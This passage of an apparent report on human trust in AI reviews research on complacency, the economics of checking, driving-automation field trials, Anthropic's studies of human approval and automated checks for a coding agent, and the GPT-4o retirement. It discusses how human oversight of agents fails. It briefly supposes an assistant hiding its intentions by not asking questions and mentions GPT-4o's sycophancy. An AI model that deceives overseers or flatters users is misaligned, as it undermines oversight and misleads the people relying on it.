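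The warning seemed to do very little. When it appeared on its own, the human score stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where the system had detected too much trust. Since that score depends mainly on acceptance, the warning apparently changed neither people's behaviour nor their ratings in most cases. People also often failed to react when the chatbot's answers got worse. The human score stayed the same in 16 of 25 such cases.

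Correcting the chatbot's answers worked better by the system's own measure. A hidden operator could add instructions to a participant's request to introduce a flaw in the answer or fix one. All six corrections made while a user was trusting too much narrowed the gap because each raised the machine score, though the human score also rose in three cases. If a correction really improves the answer, this is a good way to close the gap because it makes the chatbot more deserving of the trust it already has, but it doesn't make the user better at noticing the next bad answer.

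The machine score was a poor measure of reliability. Its starting value, 0.925, was the underlying model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and was not based on the model's performance in hiring, finance or law. Because this value was so high, every participant started the session classified as trusting too little. The score then changed when an observer judged that an event made the chatbot more or less trustworthy. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by hand and did not test alternatives.

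Timing created another false signal, because the machine score changed before the participant had seen the new answer and the human score changed only afterwards. In one legal session, a flaw lowered the machine score to 0.49 while the human score was still 0.88. The system recorded severe overtrust, although the participant had not yet read the flawed answer. One step later, the human score fell to 0.65.

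Participants also tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but rejected inaccurate ones where the right answer was clear. The system's single trust score can't represent this distinction, so a monitor of this kind could misread a user whose trust has high functional specificity. Ding and colleagues present the work as a trial of the design, not as a test of whether any intervention improves calibration.

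### Six months of solving problems with AI

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute who had no special help with calibration. They ran three surveys over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Between the first and third surveys, the share of participants using AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale.

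Each survey included four mathematical problems of increasing complexity, which participants could solve with ChatGPT if they wished. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on the next three. Confidence fell much less, and on the most complex problem the share of people who believed their solution was correct exceeded the share of correct answers by 34.6 percentage points. Fewer said they could prove it was correct. Confidence was most excessive where errors were most common, as it is for the user who trusts her assistant 80% on everything.

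The size of that gap is uncertain. Only people who had used ChatGPT for a problem answered the questions about confidence, while the accuracy figures appear to cover everyone's answers. With so few participants, one person can change a percentage by more than four points. The people in the three groups were not all the same, and the study had no comparison group and no tests of statistical significance. The study shows that large errors in confidence can occur alongside daily use, but not that one causes the other.

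The study also relied on people's own judgement of whether they could verify an answer. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future research give people AI solutions with deliberate errors and measure how many they find. The bookkeeper's firm could likewise add ten wrong matches, some obvious and some subtle, to a month of payments and count how many she catches before the money leaves the account.

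## Human oversight and the decline of checking

Oversight catches failures only if the bookkeeper still checks her assistant's work carefully after months of it usually being right. Studies of control rooms, cars and coding assistants suggest that many people stop checking carefully.

### Complacency

Complacency is the decline in checking that follows a run of good performance. The main explanations for it have more to do with the job than with the person's character. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes what happens to the operators of industrial plants when a computer takes over the controls and their job becomes watching it. The paper cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when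 the alarm fails, and operators don't monitor equipment well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a bookkeeper can click "approve" without noticing what is being approved.

People who only monitor a system also lose the practice that makes them good at monitoring it. An experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for years may be clumsy when she has to run it by hand, which will probably be when something unusual has gone wrong. She also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later generations could not be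 expected to have. The bookkeeper can spot an expense in the wrong tax category because she spent years choosing the categories herself, but a trainee who starts with the assistant may never learn to do this.

A firm installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge in general terms whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable, roughly as the bookkeeper does when she reads her one-page summary in the morning.

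Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who has too little to do, the people in whom *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found complacency had too much to do, and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. On this paper's account, the bookkeeper would check the payments well on a quiet afternoon but badly on deadline day. The paper, a review of experiments, found complacency in experts as well as beginners. It also found that simple practice did not overcome complacency, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on practice.

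### When checking stops being worth the effort

People may also stop checking because it no longer pays. A check is worth making if

probability of failure × loss × chance of catching the failure > cost of the check.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong payment costs the firm $1,000, and each check takes 20 cents' worth of the bookkeeper's time. If she would catch 90% of the errors, a check saves 90 cents on average and is well worth making. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If she caught errors at that rate, a check would save less than 14 cents on average, which is less than it costs. She has to catch at least 20% of errors for the checks to break even.

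A glance is cheaper than a careful check. If it costs 2 cents and catches 13.6% of errors, it still gains the firm about 12 cents per payment, but a careful check gains 70 cents. The firm's gain also depends on who bears the loss from errors. If clients bear nine-tenths of it, a careful check saves the firm only 9 cents, so the firm has a reason to skip checks that would be worthwhile for the firm and its clients combined.

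However, the bookkeeper doesn't know the true failure rate and has to estimate it from the errors she finds. If she catches 13.6% of all errors and never hears about the rest, she will believe that about one payment in 7,400 is wrong. Her poor checking therefore makes even a careful check seem to save only 12 cents, less than it costs.

The inequality also leaves out what she can learn from checking. Suppose an update raises the error rate to one payment in 20. If she checks every payment and catches 90% of errors, she will find the first one after about 22 payments on average. If she checks one payment in ten at random, it will take about 220 payments. If she has stopped checking, she will find out when a supplier complains. Occasional checks can therefore be worth making even when they cost more than the errors they prevent.

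Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, add developers to the calculation, since a company may take less care if its customers have stopped checking. Their model treats trust as reduced monitoring, a behaviour rather than an attitude. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer can provide safe AI, which costs extra, or unsafe AI, which risks a penalty. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and others check it every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. A user who builds trust checks every round until she has seen three safe ones, then checks only a quarter of the time. The last type checks less often once she has learned to distrust a developer.

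In the main example, a user gains 4 points per round from safe AI and loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. If each check deducts 0.5 points and the developer is safe, a user who checks every round earns 3.5 points per round, one who builds trust earns 3.76, and one who never checks earns 4. So wherever systems are safe, the users who check least do best, and others have a reason to copy them.

The outcome of the simulations depended on the cost of checking. The penalty in these runs was only a fifth of the extra cost of safety, but developers still settled on safe AI when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled as users relaxed, developers cut corners, and users became watchful again. At a cost of 1, most users adopted without checking, developers took advantage, and adoption collapsed. In further simulations, where users and developers learned by trial and error, even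 a small share of users who still checked occasionally could keep developers honest, which benefited users who never checked.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI requires penalties above the extra cost of safety and checks easy enough for users to keep making some. In their equations, penalties matter more than this conclusion suggests. Once the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety, it is stable for everyone to adopt and nobody to check, because unsafe developers in the model are penalized whether or not any user has noticed a problem. In practice, somebody has to find the problem first. The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether a system is safe, but users who catch one failure in seven would put much less pressure on a developer.

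### A month behind the wheel

Cars with partial automation give ordinary drivers the job that Bainbridge described. The car stays in its lane and holds a set speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, and MIT's AgeLab lent such cars to volunteers for a month at a time and filmed them driving.

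In the first study, ten drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month became more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS (2020) corrected these figures after publishing *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, because it had found errors in the video coding. It also dropped the study's other ten drivers, who had Range Rovers, because their data had not gone through the same validation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found no such problem with disengagement when drivers used cruise control that managed only speed and distance. Those drivers were about as attentive as when they drove unaided, or more so.

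The figure of 17 is for taking both hands off the wheel, which is rare. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) recorded it in less than 1% of highway driving time in *Rinse and repeat*, a larger study of 29 people in the same model of Volvo. Distraction was much more common. In that study it meant eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that takes both eyes and hands.

Volvo updated the software twice during the larger study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Ten people drove before either update. Another ten drove after the first update, which made the automatic steering cut out less often. The last nine drove after the second, which added stronger reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, with a symbol that turned from amber to red and tones that grew more urgent.

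In both groups without the stronger reminders, drivers were more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. Distraction didn't increase in the group with the stronger reminders, but only because it was already high at the start. Throughout the month, drivers in that group were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, IIHS reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

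The study does not establish that the reminders backfired, because this group differed from the other two in other ways. The researchers had recruited it for its highway mileage, and its training stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about the system's limits. Its members also used their phones more, holding one for 9% of their highway time, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% in the other groups. With only nine people in the group, one or two could account for much of the difference. The study does show that stronger reminders were not enough to keep these drivers attentive. The car could sense only whether their hands were on the wheel, not where they were looking.

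The third study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), looked at reminders more closely. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. When the car detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a silent visual reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it escalated to sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

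| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Drivers already holding the wheel when a reminder began | 80% | 43% |

The video shows that the drivers had learned how the reminders worked, although the escalated warnings and lockouts alone would suggest that they had become more careful. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share spent looking at neither the road nor the display rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

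The bottom row of the table suggests one reason why. In the first week, four out of five reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to notice. Drivers may have learned from these early false alarms to clear reminders without looking up. There were only 16 lockouts, 12 of them involving the same driver, which is too few to say much about.

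None of these studies tested whether the drivers' trust had grown to match what the cars could do, and the samples were too small to measure crashes. But they show that drivers became less attentive within weeks, even though they could be hurt if the system failed. IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had identified disengaged drivers as a major factor in every inquiry it had seen into a fatal crash involving partial automation.

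### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

According to Anthropic's February 2026 study of people who use its coding assistant, Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the assistant run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the assistant more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of its work), compared with about 5% for new users.

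Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of "active monitoring", in which experienced users have found a more efficient way to supervise. These users may instead have mostly stopped checking, and interrupt more for other reasons.

A rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users are catching more errors, because they also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the assistant was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

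The rise in interruptions could also come entirely from the switch in settings. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that these rates never change with experience. If the share of work done without approvals grows from 20% to 40%, interruptions will grow from 5% to 9%, the same increase Anthropic found, even though nobody has become more watchful. In that case, users would still be interrupting work without approvals quite often, which counts against the idea that they had stopped checking but doesn't show that they had got better at it.

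Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks, which need more human input, could also explain the rise. The most experienced users are also unusual. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who got poor results from the assistant early on had less reason to keep using it that much.

Between August and December 2025, the assistant's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures support the more charitable reading, since the employees seem to have reduced their supervision as the system improved, as they would if their trust were well founded. But programmers can run code to see whether it works, while a bookkeeper has no equivalent test for whether an expense is in the right category. Anthropic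 notes that the same shift may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the work needs as much expertise as doing it.

Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, though these are the tasks where a reviewer most needs to know what happened along the way.

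### An experiment with planted commands

Records of approvals and interruptions can't show how many dangerous actions people miss. To measure that, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

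The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% when they had answered 50 or more requests before it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers and don't track any one person's attention over time. Still, the decline is consistent with Bainbridge and the driving studies.

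An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of how long the session had lasted. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with the automated check as the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the outcome. The design may also have understated how well people check requests when their own files are at risk. The testers weren't working on their own code, so their loss from a failure, in terms of the inequality, was close to zero, and they had little reason to read each request.

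Behaviour in real sessions suggests that the problem isn't confined to paid testers. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes before it starts work. The low refusal rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. The gap between the two rates is more informative. A plan arrives once, in plain language, and the user knows best whether it matches what she wants. Permission requests arrive by the dozen, often in the middle of something else, and require her to judge the side effects of a line of code. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not to the user's taste, so the 39% measures engagement rather than how many dangers people spot.

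Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions. Still, the result does not support the idea that manual approval was catching the worst mistakes. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if people read more carefully than the testers did when the possible loss is large.

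Both readings of the February data could then be right about different kinds of failure. An experienced programmer can see when the assistant has misunderstood the task or is making no progress, and she interrupts it. She has no such warning when a single dangerous command appears in a long series of harmless ones. Rising interruptions are reasonable evidence that experienced users still follow the general direction of the work, but hardly any evidence that they would catch a rare and serious error. An experiment could test this by planting harmless but alarming requests in the ordinary sessions of new and experienced users who had agreed to take part, and comparing how many each group refused.

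### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether trained professionals do better when the work is in their own field. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves, so they knew which ones a good reviewer should overrule. The first ten were all correct, so the radiologists briefly saw the supposed system perform well, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

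| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which of its doctors could catch a mistake. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time.

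Experience reading mammograms helped them. Gradual use of an assistant instead gives people experience with the assistant, and may leave them with less experience of the task if they do less of the work themselves. A bookkeeper who still does some of the accounts by hand each month keeps up the skill she needs to review the rest.

### Which kinds of oversight produce evidence

Some forms of oversight stop errors but reveal little about how reliable the system is, while others reveal more but stop fewer errors. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 payments a month and gets 20 of them wrong. If the bookkeeper glances at every payment and catches 13.6% of the errors, she will stop about three. If she instead traces 100 randomly chosen payments back to their invoices and catches 90% of the errors among them, she will stop about two. But if she takes what she finds at face value, she will estimate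 an error rate of 0.3% from the glances and 1.8% from the sample, which is much closer to the true rate of 2%. The two methods take the same amount of time if tracing a payment takes ten times as long as glancing at it.

A long list of approvals is therefore poor evidence about a system unless someone knows how many errors the reviewer tends to miss. The firm can estimate this by planting errors. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they will then stop trusting it. The firm can avoid this by telling the bookkeeper afterwards which errors it planted, so that she doesn't blame the assistant for them.

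Reviewing plans gives the bookkeeper evidence about how the assistant works, so she may foresee a problem. But the assistant may carry out a good plan badly, so she still needs to check some of the results.

The assistant's questions can also help with oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude Code has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Its questions show users where it has doubts but not where it is confidently wrong, and a system that hid its intentions could choose not to ask.

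Automated checks seem to be the best of these protections, at least against the commands in Anthropic's experiment, but they change what the user learns. If a check blocks a dangerous action and the assistant finds a safer way to finish, she may see only the finished task. Her good experience is then evidence about the assistant and the check together, but only weak evidence of how the assistant would behave without the check. She would learn more about the assistant's trustworthiness from the record of blocked actions than from another month of smooth results.

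The automated check in Claude Code also returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. From then on she has to approve each action herself. Bainbridge worried about this situation, in which someone who has had little to do for weeks has to take over because something unusual is happening. If the bookkeeper's assistant worked this way, reviewing a batch of payments by hand each month, with a few planted errors among them, would keep her in practice and show whether she could still do the job.

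## Whether trust carries over to a more capable successor

Suppose the bookkeeper's vendor replaces the model behind her assistant and announces that the new one can also prepare tax returns. She might trust the new model as much as the old one, trust it with payments but not with taxes, or start over with no trust in it. How people respond in this situation is a factual question, separate from whether their response is justified.

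### From one task to another

Trust transfer occurs when trust carries over from one task or system to another. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* by having 32 people watch machines at work in two settings. In a laboratory resembling a studio apartment, a real robot picked up objects and moved around the room. In a virtual-reality simulator, participants sat in the driver's seat of a self-driving car as it parked, merged into traffic or crossed junctions.

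Each setting had 12 tasks, which participants sorted into four equal groups by type and difficulty. Picking up a plastic cup was an easy task, for example, and following a person around the room was a hard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks. They then watched it attempt two other tasks from a single group, where it either succeeded at both or failed at both, and rated the original three again. They had not seen the machine attempt those three, so a change in the ratings meant that trust or distrust had carried over.

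Soh and colleagues tested four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People's trust is more alike for tasks of the same type | Supported. For the household robot, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the observed one by 0.28 points if the type was the same and 1.78 if it was different |
| Watching a machine changes trust more for similar tasks | Supported. Trust in the other type of task also changed, but by less |
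| Trust passes more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones | Supported. For the car, the gap after a success was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones |
| Distrust passes more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones | Not statistically significant, though the data pointed that way |

People who saw a machine succeed at a hard task mostly assumed it could do easier ones, but success at an easy task raised their trust in it for hard tasks much less. It makes sense that failure at an easy task would also lower trust in harder ones, and one participant reasoned that a robot that couldn't get around a stationary object probably couldn't follow a moving one. But the experiment doesn't establish that people in general reason this way. Even the result for successes seems to rest on about 16 people in each setting, since the other half of the participants saw failures.

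Soh and colleagues also built models of how this happens. In one of them, a success or failure at one task affects a person's confidence in another task according to how similar the two seem to her:

similarity = exp(−*d*²),

where *d* is the distance between the tasks in her mind, which the model estimates from the words that describe them. If a success raises her confidence in the observed task by one unit, it raises her confidence by 0.78 for a task at distance 0.5, by 0.37 at distance 1, and by only 0.02 at distance 2.

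An easy task and a hard one are the same distance apart in either direction, so under this rule alone trust would transfer equally well both ways. To explain the asymmetry, Soh and colleagues add the person's initial view of how difficult each task is. Evidence from easy tasks then has to overcome a low initial expectation about hard ones. Their models predicted trust in new tasks, and trust among new people, better than earlier models that give each robot a single trust score.

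This result is awkward for the proposal to build trust gradually, which starts people on easy tasks because mistakes there do little harm. A vendor usually wants people to use the successor for harder work, but trust carries over least well from easy tasks to harder ones. After a year of correctly matched payments, the bookkeeper would probably let the new model match payments but would be slower to let it prepare a tax return. Watching it prepare a difficult return correctly would increase her trust in it for both jobs more than the matched payments would.

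A general survey could easily miss the difference. Participants also answered a standard questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their scores correlated very strongly (0.93 to 0.94) with their trust in the robot on unseen tasks that matched the observed ones in type and difficulty, but only moderately (0.5 to 0.6) with their trust in it on tasks of another type. A vendor that asks customers how much they trust "the assistant" may mostly be measuring their trust in it for the kinds of tasks it already does.

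These experiments changed the task but kept the same machine, whereas a successor often changes both. Earlier findings differ on whether one machine's failure lowers trust in others. Lee and Moray's operators did not trust similar controllers less after one failed, but in de Visser and colleagues' experiment, one faulty drone somewhat reduced trust in three that worked perfectly. When a new model keeps an old name, users may not think of it as a separate machine.

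### Capability and intention

People also form beliefs about what a machine is trying to do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) used an online game with 400 players to separate these beliefs from beliefs about the machine's ability. In each round, a simulated drone was about to choose between two locations, and the player could either let it decide or give up some points to choose for it.

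On the first mission, a search for targets, players saw the result of each of five rounds, so they could learn how well the drone handled bad weather and how much risk it tended to take. They then played two new missions, mapping and firefighting, without seeing any results. Mapping required the same skill in bad weather, but both locations carried the same risk. Firefighting required a different skill but again involved a choice between more and less risk.

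Players' beliefs about the drone's capability carried over better from searching to mapping than to firefighting, while their beliefs about its appetite for risk carried over better to firefighting. On a 100-point scale, their capability ratings shifted by an average of 14 points between searching and mapping and 17 between searching and firefighting. Their risk ratings shifted by 22 points for mapping and 16 for firefighting. Both differences were statistically significant, although the one for capability was small.

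Players who reported more trust in the drone were more likely to let it decide, but reported trust alone predicted their choices poorly. Xie and colleagues could explain the choices much better once they included beliefs about capability and intention. Players who preferred risky options tended to hand control to a drone they saw as a risk-taker, while cautious players tended to take it back. The half of the players who thought a human was choosing the locations reported more trust than the others but did not hand over control significantly more often.

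People could therefore trust a more capable successor more in one respect and less in another. The bookkeeper might believe the new model is better at tax law than the old one but suspect that it claims deductions she would consider too aggressive. If so, she might report high trust in it and still do the return herself.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

A much larger group faced such a change in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI called GPT-5 its most advanced model. Within hours, users were protesting under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers (*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, The Decoder, 2026).

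In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, ending the reprieve after six months. Business customers could keep using the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

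In the retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style. By the time of the notice, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. That share is a poor measure of how many people would have preferred the old model, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

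*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. More than half fit none of the study's categories. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Another believed their companion, Rui, could not exist without GPT-4o. A creative professional who had treated the model as a business partner called its sudden loss a huge blow.

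The share of posts that express attachment depends heavily on who wrote them. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

Some of the anger concerned how OpenAI made the change. Lai found that 31% of posts explicitly complaining about losing the choice of model also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts with this complaint were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. There were only 72 of them, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that some users might have objected less to GPT-5 if OpenAI had offered it alongside the old model from the start.

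### What the protesters had trusted

When GPT-4o disappeared, people who trusted AI in general could have moved to another company's chatbot, and those who trusted OpenAI could have taken its word that GPT-5 was better. But trust that depended on GPT-4o's particular manner would not have carried over to either replacement.

Wu's study covers the whole dispute, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main theme of only 2.3% of the posts that were clear enough to classify. The most common theme, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's response to the protest and whether users could trust the company. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.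 Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for continued access to GPT-4o.

These users seem to have trusted mainly one model's manner. That trust did not extend to the model's maker, and replacing the model may have damaged whatever trust they had in the company. One user in Lai's sample told OpenAI's chief executive that the decision was a "really great way to lose our trust forever".

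Both samples exaggerate this pattern, because the protesters selected themselves. People who were happy with GPT-5 or had quietly switched to a rival had no reason to post under #keep4o. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each on average. The protest shows that trust can fail to carry over to a more capable successor, but these samples can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

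The classification in Wu's study is also provisional. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and so far only its classification of the reasons has been checked against a human reader's, on a sample of 200 posts. Agreement ranged from moderate to good for the main categories. The category that combines trust with emotional support is also broader than trust as Lee and See define it, because a user may miss a comforting companion without having relied on it to be right.

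In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including ones about grief, panic attacks and self-harm, and ran each one five times with three OpenAI models. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
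| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice scored as unsafe. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

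Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's less predictable replies included a few unusually perceptive ones, and that users remembered these but did not notice its failures. They did not test this explanation on users, and it does not easily explain why o4-mini, whose empathy scores varied even more, attracted no comparable devotion. They reply that ordinary users seldom talked to o4-mini.

The study doesn't settle whether the protesters were wrong about GPT-5. It tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o, and used fixed scripts in which the user never reacts to what the model says. No human rated the replies, and the judge was a commercial product of a company that one of the two researchers founded. The empathy scale may also leave out what people missed about GPT-4o, such as playfulness, familiar turns of phrase or the readiness to agree that had forced OpenAI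 to withdraw an update of the model in April 2025. If people trusted GPT-4o for qualities like these, a successor could equal it on every measure in the table and still seem unfamiliar.

### Acceptance without trust

Most ChatGPT users did not join the protest, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority of usage had moved to newer models. This is evidence that people relied on the successor and perhaps accepted it, but not that they trusted it, because many probably used the app without thinking about which model it ran.

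Acceptance can grow even when people learn nothing new about a system. The psychologists Freedman and Fraser showed the general effect in *Compliance without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked the women to let a team of five or six men spend two hours going through the house and listing the products in it. About 53% of the women who had answered the first questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call. In a second experiment, people who had put up a tiny sign about safe driving were far more willing to have a large, ugly one in their front garden.

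People who answer questions about soap learn nothing about whether it is wise to let six strangers search their cupboards. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees to such things. Later reviews of many similar experiments found a smaller and less consistent effect, so Freedman and Fraser's figures are probably not typical.

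Each small step the bookkeeper agrees to during her year may likewise make the next one easier to accept. She also sees good results, so her growing acceptance could come from the evidence, from the habit of agreeing, or from both. An experiment could separate these explanations by having two groups agree to the same small steps and showing only one group the results. If both groups then accepted the larger step equally often, seeing the results would have had little effect on their decision.

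A little control can also make people more willing to use an imperfect model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to forecast students' test scores accurately and let them choose whether to use a statistical model that they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. In another experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts by only two points chose the model about as often as people who could adjust them by ten.

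People learn nothing about how good a forecast is from being allowed to adjust it, but they accept an imperfect system more readily when they can, apparently almost regardless of how much control they get. Users may sensibly want control over a system that can fail. But as a form of human oversight, a button for approving each action could make users comfortable with an agent even if they approve most of its dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

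### What people will let an agent do

In October 2026, the market research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 Australian adults about personal AI agents. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that only 26% would consider using one, while 51% would not and the rest were unsure. The survey also asked which of ten everyday tasks people would let an agent do without checking with them first.

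| Task without approval | Share who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Adding items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiating a lower bill | 19% |
| Managing a calendar | 17% |
| Making a restaurant reservation | 17% |
| Booking flights or holidays | 8% |
| Making a purchase | 7% |
| None of the ten tasks | 50% |

People's willingness depends on what they could lose. The bookkeeper, for example, might let an agent file receipts but not pay suppliers. Age also matters, and 65% of Australians over 55 would allow none of the tasks. Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions and found them somewhat more open, as 32% would consider an agent and 40% would allow none of the tasks. Americans in a YouGov poll were also cautious when the stakes were higher, and about 65% definitely would not let AI fly their passenger plane without human oversight. Even negotiating the price of a major purchase,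 one of the most acceptable tasks, appealed to only 28%.

Conjointly's researcher concluded that agents will earn trust in Australia "in small, low-risk steps". That may be right, but the survey didn't test it. People named the tasks they would hand over to an agent today, and nobody followed up with them to see whether an agent that managed their shopping list well made them more willing to let it book a holiday.

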